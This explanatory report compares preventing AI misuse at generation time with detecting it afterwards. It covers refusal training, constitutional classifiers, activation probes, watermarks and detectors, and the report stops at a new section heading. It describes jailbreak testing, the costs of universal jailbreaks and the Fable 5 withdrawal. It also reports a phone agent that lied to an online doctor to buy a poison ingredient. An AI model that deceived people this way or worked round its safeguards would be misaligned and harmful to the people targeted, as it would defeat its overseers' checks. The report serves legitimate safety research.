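# Detecting AI misuse after the fact versus preventing it at generation time

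## What are the two strategies, and at what point does each act?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video and computer code. Some people misuse them to make sexual pictures of classmates, clone the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money, or look for technical help with a weapon. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints of internet crime involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre that year and about 4% of the losses. The count is rough, since victims who never learn that a voice was cloned have no reason to mention AI.

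Generation-time prevention stops an AI system from producing a harmful output when someone asks for it. After-the-fact detection finds the output, or the person who made it, once the output exists.

Both strategies concern misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the condition that the use must go against the developer's wishes. Under that narrower definition, people who use DeepNude, an app built to undress people in photographs, are not misusing it, because they are doing what its developer intended. The broader definition is better for comparing defences because it covers cases where the developer wants the harm. Such a developer will install no safeguards,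 so most of what anyone else can do comes after the fact.

### From request to harm

Anderljung and Hazell break misuse into a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. Someone first acquires the capabilities needed for the misuse. The misuse then does harm by some route, for instance when people see a fake image. Afterwards, others can respond by punishing the culprit or compensating the victim. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter piece by Anderljung and Hazell, illustrates the chain with a sexual deepfake, and the same example shows where each defence acts.

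Access rules act before a user types anything. A provider can check who its customers are, compare them with lists of known scammers and shut out people it has already banned. It can also keep the model on its own servers, so that users can only send it requests through an interface. The provider loses that control with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. For example, users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

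Then he makes his request. The developer may have removed sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E 2, so that the model is bad at producing them. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse such requests. A safety classifier, which is a separate automated system, may check requests and outputs and block those it classifies as harmful. A classifier that checks outputs acts after the picture already exists on the provider's server. This is still prevention because the man has not received the picture, so the line between the two strategies is, more exactly, delivery to the user.

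If all these measures fail, he has his picture, and anything defenders do next is after the fact. The provider can review its stored requests and outputs for patterns of misuse (usage monitoring). If he posts the picture, the platform can look for it with a passive detector, which judges from the content alone whether AI made it, or by matching the file against fingerprints of images already known to be abusive. Even if the platform knows that AI made the picture, it still needs to know whether the picture is explicit and shows a real person. If the platform finds the picture and decides against it, it removes it. Punishment comes last and can mean a closed account or a criminal trial. It requires establishing which model, account or person produced the picture (attribution).

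Usage monitoring has features of both strategies, but it counts as an after-the-fact measure because the provider starts from a record of something the user has already asked for, and often already received. Monitoring can detect that request but can prevent only later ones. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* lists it among techniques of prevention, because a provider that notices repeated blocked requests can warn the user, reduce their access or ban them. Anderljung and Hazell likewise discuss it among interventions on capabilities.

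A defender who waits has more evidence about whether a request is misuse. When the request arrives, a safeguard has little to go on beyond the words. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about the most effective ways to hack a certain network, which could come from a thief or from a security engineer whose job is to find vulnerabilities. Such a request is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Later, a defender can see what the person produced and did with it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer later measures, and reserve restrictions on capabilities for cases where the harm is large, later measures fall short, or a restriction can be narrow. The drawback of waiting is that the harm may already have happened.

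### Why a watermark counts as detection

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into content during generation and that someone with the key can read later. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate each time. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes a system that shifts those probabilities slightly. Over a long enough passage, the shifts leave a pattern in the choice of words that a reader does not notice but a program can compare with the expected pattern. For video, the company embeds the mark in the pixels of every frame.

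Watermarks are added at generation, but they belong with detection after the fact rather than with refusals and classifiers. The system still delivers the harmful picture, and the victim is no better off until somebody checks for the mark and acts on the result. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the technique "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries". Clifford excludes watermarking from his survey of prevention for the same reason: it reduces the harm a misuse causes but doesn't prevent the misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) places it in a layer of monitoring after deployment, behind training and classifiers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) again lists it apart from content filters, among tools for observing how AI content spreads.

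Anderljung and Hazell place watermarks at the capabilities stage, as a way of "amending" misuse, which means changing it so that later measures work better against it. They differ from the others mostly because they sort measures by where the provider has to do the work, rather than by where the benefit arises. Their placement highlights that a watermark, like a refusal, depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, while a passive detector does not.

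A watermark can also prevent misuse through deterrence. Someone who knows that a picture will be traced to his account may never ask for it, and Anderljung and Hazell expect traceable outputs to discourage further attempts. But this deterrence depends on detection, because it works only to the extent that he expects someone to read the mark and pursue him. The same applies to signed origin records, which are cryptographically signed data attached to a file to state what made or edited it.

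### Three cases, and when each becomes irreversible

How long a defender can afford to wait depends on the kind of misuse.

When someone asks a chatbot for help making a chemical or biological weapon, the point of no return comes when they read the answer, because the knowledge can't be taken back. The answer is in a private conversation and the reader need never publish it, so a platform has nothing to find or remove. Only the provider's own records would show what happened. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help people create biological weapons.

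A user who has read a harmful answer can't unlearn it, but reading it does not yet injure anyone. In 2021 two researchers reversed the way a drug-discovery system scored toxicity and within hours had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted by the system to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell, who recount the episode, point out that a toxin is dangerous only if someone can also produce and distribute it. They think controls on those physical steps, such as screening orders to chemical synthesis companies, probably matter even more than controls on the AI system. Detection can therefore still prevent injury after the user has read the answer, provided that the record of the conversation can be used to find him before he carries out his plan.

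**A sexual deepfake of a real person.** In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. The harm becomes irreversible when the image is shared, because a platform can remove the copies it finds but can never be sure it has found them all. Before then, the image is on only one device and can be destroyed by deleting it.

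The harm begins before the picture is shared. A blackmailer can use a picture he has shown only to the victim, and in polling most people regard merely making such images as deeply harmful. Prevention can spare the victim all of this, while detection can at best limit how many people see the picture. If detection leads only to a label saying that AI made the picture, the label corrects a false belief about what the woman did but leaves the picture in view. Bengio and colleagues point out that child sexual abuse material does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic, and much of their point also applies to deepfakes of adults.

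Scammers can use AI to write messages or clone a voice. The FBI's figure for AI-related losses includes "family in distress" calls made with cloned voices, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. In a typical call, what sounds like a relative pleads for money to be sent at once. In the written version, a language model drafts messages in bulk, each fitted to its recipient. One such message may look just like honest marketing, so the model has little reason to refuse to write it and a classifier has little evidence for flagging it.

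The victim loses no money to the message or call until they pay, so detection can act at any point between first contact and payment. Money can sometimes be recovered even after payment, because an FBI team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. In 2025 the team tried this in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The share was 61% for transfers within the United States, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, which implies about 52% for international ones. In one case from August 2025, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers, and the receiving bank still held all of it when the request came.

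These figures cover fraud of every kind, with or without AI, and only the incidents in which the team started the procedure. The frozen money equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported in 2025. Thieves move money on to further accounts, and the takeover of a single bank account can involve fifty or more simultaneous transfers to different banks. The money can be frozen only for a short time after the theft, and most victims miss that window.

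Detection after the fact can also reduce the harm from long-running scams, because the victim pays more than once. In an operation against cryptocurrency investment fraud, the FBI notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. The warnings came too late for payments already made, but they stopped later ones as prevention at generation time would have.

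### How to count errors

Every defence that sorts harmful items from innocent ones will miss some of the harmful ones and flag some of the innocent ones. The invented counts below are for a safety classifier that has checked 2,000 requests.

| | Harmful | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 1,710 | 1,730 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 90 of 1,800, or 5%. Anderljung and Hazell use the ratio of the first rate to the second, here 18, as one measure of how precisely a safeguard targets misuse without affecting other use.

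A safety classifier tests for harm, while a passive detector tests for AI origin. For a passive detector, flagging an AI-made birthday card is therefore a true positive, and passing over a genuine photograph used for blackmail is a true negative. Even a passive detector that made no errors would not show which flagged items had hurt anyone.

Most classifiers and detectors give each item a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful items and also more of the innocent ones, so a pair of rates describes only one setting. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all settings at once. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random innocent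 one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S_harmful > S_innocent) + ½ P(S_harmful = S_innocent)

If three harmful items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two innocent ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one harmful and one innocent item. The harmful item scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The same calculation works for a detector of AI-made content, with AI-made items in place of harmful ones and real items in place of innocent ones.

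A high AUROC can mislead because it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. A platform that checks millions of pictures a day cannot use a threshold that flags a third of the harmless ones, however many harmful ones it catches. The true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, is more useful for such a platform.

The base rate is the share of checked items that are harmful. In the table it is 200 in 2,000, or 10%, which is far higher than most providers or platforms would see in practice. If the base rate falls while the true and false positive rates stay the same, each flag is less likely to be correct, and when harmful items are rare enough, most flags fall on innocent people.

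## How do safeguards at generation time work, and how hard are they to get past?

Providers mainly use refusal training and safety classifiers to stop harmful outputs before they reach the user. People who want those outputs anyway look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

### Refusal training

A language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it continues a request for a poison recipe about as readily as a request for a cake recipe. The developer then trains it further on example conversations and rewards replies that fit the developer's policy, which means refusals when the request is harmful. This training shifts the probabilities of the model's next words so that a refusal becomes the most likely response to a harmful request, rather than giving the model a list of banned topics.

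Some developers train models to do more than refuse. OpenAI trains its models to reason through written safety rules before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It also trains them to give "safe completions", answering as far as the rules allow and leaving out dangerous details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests of safe completions for difficult prompts, users under 18 and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software).

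Refusal training requires almost no extra compute per request, because the model that answers is also the one that refuses. But the model generalises imperfectly from its training examples, so it may fail to refuse a harmful request in an unusual form. In early 2025 Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model's training alone blocked only 14% of them. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the figure applies to skilled attackers, not to people who simply ask.

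### How a safety classifier learns what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain, which in effect removes the model's safeguards there. A novice trying to make a weapon would gain little from a trick that works only once, because they need help with many separate steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

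Building a classifier starts with a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list classes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production as harmful. It classes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry as harmless. Without the harmless examples, a classifier would tend to flag chemistry in general.

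A language model without refusal training then writes requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests so that the classifier also learns what not to block. Because nearly all this material is synthetic, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and building a new training set.

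Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers, both of them language models themselves. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it, because users expect to see words as they appear. After every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises this quantity:

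L = λ·L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

T is the length of the answer in tokens, y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if harmless, and p_k is the classifier's estimate of y after the first k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty equal to −ln p_k for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, the penalty is 0.11 if the estimate is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The sum runs over every token, so the classifier lowers its penalty by recognising harm early. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and a larger λ keeps the classifier closer to a normal language model.

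### What the first tests found

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

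The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a second version and tested it on the 10,000 synthetic prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

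A success rate of 4.4% per prompt offers less protection than it suggests against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, 16 would give a better-than-even chance of at least one success. Similar prompts tend to fail together, so real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why Anthropic also needed people who would persist and adapt.

Anthropic tested its classifiers in a public demonstration in February 2025, which challenged participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic judged borderline. The conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough,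 which a real weapon-maker could learn only by trying the instructions, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, a few days of public effort, with a $20,000 prize on offer, were enough to defeat the safeguards completely.

### Cheaper screening and internal probes

Further testing exposed a weakness in giving each classifier only half of the conversation, because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question that prompted them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Successful attacks became rarer, but the new classifier used 50% more computation than the pair.

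To reduce compute, they arranged classifiers in a cascade. The first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage, which decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can set the first threshold low and catch almost everything harmful. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute per exchange was therefore about 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of what it would be if the second stage checked everything.

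The last step made the first stage almost free. As a model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations at every token, and normally discards them. A linear probe reuses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

p_t = σ(w·a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

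Simple probes make two kinds of mistake, and the training corrects for both. One odd token can produce a high score in an innocent answer, so the training averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens. The other problem arises when a harmful and a harmless answer open with the same innocent words. A standard loss pushes the probe towards 0.5 throughout that opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's penalty by

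w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score before conversion to a probability, the sum runs over all scored tokens s, and τ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at little cost and raise its estimate when the harmful part begins.

Combining a probe with a separate classifier also improves accuracy. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same attacks. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The final system runs the probe on all traffic. When the probe escalates an exchange, the decision is based on a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the second classifier's (0.45).

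Paid testers attacked each design in turn. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (previous pair = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attack queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
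| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation and one twenty-ninth of the previous pair's. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the large model Claude Opus 4. In a trial run on a month of real traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 study. The improvement in the table is smaller because the version of the previous pair that Cunningham and colleagues ran refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage cascade refused less than the final system does.

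The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, found one high-risk flaw after 30 hours, and found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required detail. Finding one flaw is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes the rates of all three other systems. The questions, prizes and underlying models also changed between rounds. Paid testers can also miss universal jailbreaks. They found none for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with automated tools and substantial effort.

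Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier classifiers. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, who thought it meant attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

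### The effort a jailbreak takes

Anthropic designed and graded those tests itself. Outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert using an already public jailbreak needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for both, as it had for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards.

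The 40-fold rise comes from comparing two models in one of the best-defended subjects, and the institute found much less progress elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the institute's red team (testers who play the attacker), Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours, and open-weight models did even worse.

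In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The institute and Davies attribute the gains mainly to the money and staff that companies put into particular defences. This explains why protection is uneven across types of misuse, since a classifier built for biology does nothing to stop fraud.

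Expert hours are a rough measure of a safeguard's strength. The UK AI Security Institute's testers have become more skilled, so seven hours of their time in 2025 probably represents a stronger defence than seven hours in 2023. A novice would need far longer. But someone who finds a jailbreak can share it, and the next user then needs no expertise. Automation is also starting to replace the expert. In early 2026 the institute announced a fully automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, the first automated attack it knew of to do so. The same method succeeded against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

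The institute still found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its experts needed six hours to develop it, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

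OpenAI's defences for GPT-5.6 closely resemble Anthropic's. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes and can pause the answer for a further check. A fast filter also picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the response. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, a few of them within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises OpenAI's own account, adds that these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, which makes the drop in science scores under attack somewhat less reassuring. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific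 attacks before release.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured how much it costs to find a jailbreak. It broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and had software recombine them. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, a lower bar than Anthropic's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a jailbreak that was universal in every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

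That last figure is a statistical lower bound. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, a success rate above about 0.3% is unlikely, so an attacker must expect to pay for at least several hundred attempts. The bound covers only attacks that the software could assemble. GPT-5.6 Sol could pass FAR.AI's test in July, even though the UK institute's experts had broken pre-release versions within hours, because the experts invented attacks and OpenAI had since blocked the ones they reported.

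A model can also resist universal jailbreaks and still give some harmful answers. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested two Anthropic models using an automated attacker without a human expert. The attacker's most effective method succeeded on 11.5% of harmful aims with Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% with Fable 5. Across all methods, a panel of graders confirmed 702 of Fable 5's answers as harmful. A 6% success rate would seriously hinder a weapons project that needs dozens of reliable answers, but would only briefly delay someone who wants a single abusive message.

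Known attacks, at least, are becoming less effective. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) counted how many jailbreaks collected by 0DIN, a bug-bounty company, still worked on successive Anthropic models. The number fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the last count was unfinished when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

The UK institute expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so that someone will eventually offer that ability without safeguards. It concludes that strong defences on the leading models delay that point and give others time to prepare. A safeguard that experts can break in a day may therefore still be worth having if the people most likely to do harm are not experts and cannot get the jailbreak from one.

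### Fraud and other poorly covered harms

The tests so far measured how hard it is to break safeguards in subjects where companies have built them. For many everyday harms, a user needs no jailbreak. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, studied agents that operate a phone by reading its screen, tapping and typing. They wrote 1,381 misuse tasks for 27 commercial apps, basing the tasks on real violations of Chinese laws and regulations, and gave the agents plain instructions without disguising the purpose.

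The researchers first showed each agent the phone's home screen and recorded whether it refused immediately. They then had five agents attempt 50 of the tasks on a real phone. A person had to approve each action and blocked the final harmful one, such as the tap that would have posted an abusive comment.

| Model behind the agent | Fraud tasks refused at first step | All tasks refused at first step | Refused on a real phone | Completed on a real phone |
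|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4% | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 2.8% | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Four of these five agents almost never refused fraud at the first step, and the two from Google and ByteDance refused harassment more often than fraud. The exception, GPT-5.4, refused many such tasks, so the near-zero rates elsewhere reflect what developers trained for more than a limit on what a model can recognise.

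Sun and colleagues explain the difference between harassment and fraud by how easy the harm is to see in the instruction. An instruction to post an insult contains the insult, but a fraud task often consists of sending a message or posting contact details, which is a crime only because of its content and purpose. Agents are also good at fraud tasks. When the researchers tested nine agents against recorded sequences of correct actions, fraud had the highest completion rate for almost every agent, up to 68% for GUI-Owl.

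Models also carry out instructions that they can recognise as harmful. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% of the harmful instructions when asked directly whether they were harmful, but it carried out almost all of them when given them as tasks. The researchers traced this gap to internal units associated with safety, which were much less active when the model worked as an agent. Strengthening those units restored some refusals. Larger models can also carry out harmful tasks. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and bought an ingredient for a highly toxic substance.

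The overall refusal rates need careful interpretation because the regulations behind the tasks also forbid flaunting wealth and promoting views against marriage, which many developers outside China would see no reason to refuse. This affects the fraud figures less, since deceiving people for money is illegal nearly everywhere. The commercial models in the study are also dated. It does not cover GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has released since.

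Anthropic says in a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards that they do not cover fraud and scams unless malware or another cyber element is involved, and that separate classifiers handle some of the excluded topics. The strongest defences in this section therefore protect against weapons and hacking, but do little for people targeted with cloned voices or fake investments.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

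One reported jailbreak was enough to take a leading model off the market, even in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had invested heavily. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was released to everyone, with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used so far. The company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, and testers including the US government and the UK institute had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

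Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With it, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

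Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputed the decision the same day. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It wrote that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of what is publicly known about what the jailbreak could do comes from Anthropic, which has the most to lose from it.

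By 30 June the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic had already studied, and does not measure how the model would fare against a new one.

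Part of the dispute was over what the classifiers are for. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits, low-risk dual uses such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign uses such as debugging. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups entirely. They also block much of the third as a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak has to get through fairly harmless requests before it reaches dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique had unlocked only requests in this margin. An outsider who sees a normally blocked request succeed can't easily tell whether the jailbreak also works on the dangerous ones.

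### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by drafting a common scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The sum of four scores determines the provisional level.

| Axis | What raises the score |
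|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the process ends at CJS-0, whatever its scores on the other axes. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for instance if a fix will take a long time, but they may not lower it. Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures against the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

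The scale would have let both sides in June argue about something more precise than whether a jailbreak existed. It would also have favoured Anthropic. If weaker models really could do everything in the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero and the finding would have been rated informational. To contest that score, the government would have had to name an ability that attackers could not get elsewhere.

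A jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to other available tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, once an attacker can get an ability from a rival's poorly defended model for $58, a jailbreak that extracts it from a well-defended model adds little and scores low. This fairly reflects the extra risk from one jailbreak, but it has the awkward effect that the weakest widely available model helps set the standard for all the others.

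## How well can detectors recognise AI-made content that carries no mark?

A harmful picture or recording may come from a system without safeguards, run by someone who doesn't want to label it. A passive detector needs only the file, because it looks for traces that the generator left by accident. The detector's accuracy depends on whether current generators still leave the traces it was trained to find.

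### How a detector learns

Training a detector requires two sets of files, one real and one AI-made. The detector is usually a neural network that gives each file a score, and training adjusts it until AI-made files score high and real ones score low. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it learns any difference between the two sets that helps separate them.

The traces that detectors look for in images have changed with the technology. Older generators, called generative adversarial networks (GANs), build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers. This can leave a faint checkerboard, which appears as regular peaks when software separates the picture into coarse and fine repeating patterns. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, which leaves different traces. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in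 the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes how detectors moved from looking for GAN traces to looking for diffusion traces. Many recent detectors are built by taking a large vision model that has already learned general features of pictures and training it further to tell real pictures from generated ones.

Some video detectors score single frames and average the results, while others examine how the picture changes from frame to frame. Most were built for face swaps, so they are designed for manipulation that covers the face and lasts for the whole clip. Audio detectors analyse either the raw sound wave or a spectrogram, which maps the energy at each pitch over time. They look for irregularities too fine for a listener to notice. Text detectors analyse word choice.

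A network can learn any difference that separates the real pictures from the fakes in its training set, even one unrelated to AI generation. If all the real pictures are compressed phone photographs and all the fakes are uncompressed files, the network can score perfectly by recognising compression. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes this risk for forged photographs in marketplace reviews, where real and fake pictures reach the dataset by different routes. Gushchin and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts from their own dataset. They had a model describe each real photograph, generated fakes from the descriptions, and matched the fakes to the real pictures in resolution, shape and compression.

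High scores on older benchmarks deserve some suspicion. On many of them, a very simple classifier attached to a general-purpose model scores almost as well as a specialised detector, which suggests that these benchmarks require little forensic skill.

### Why laboratory scores do not carry over

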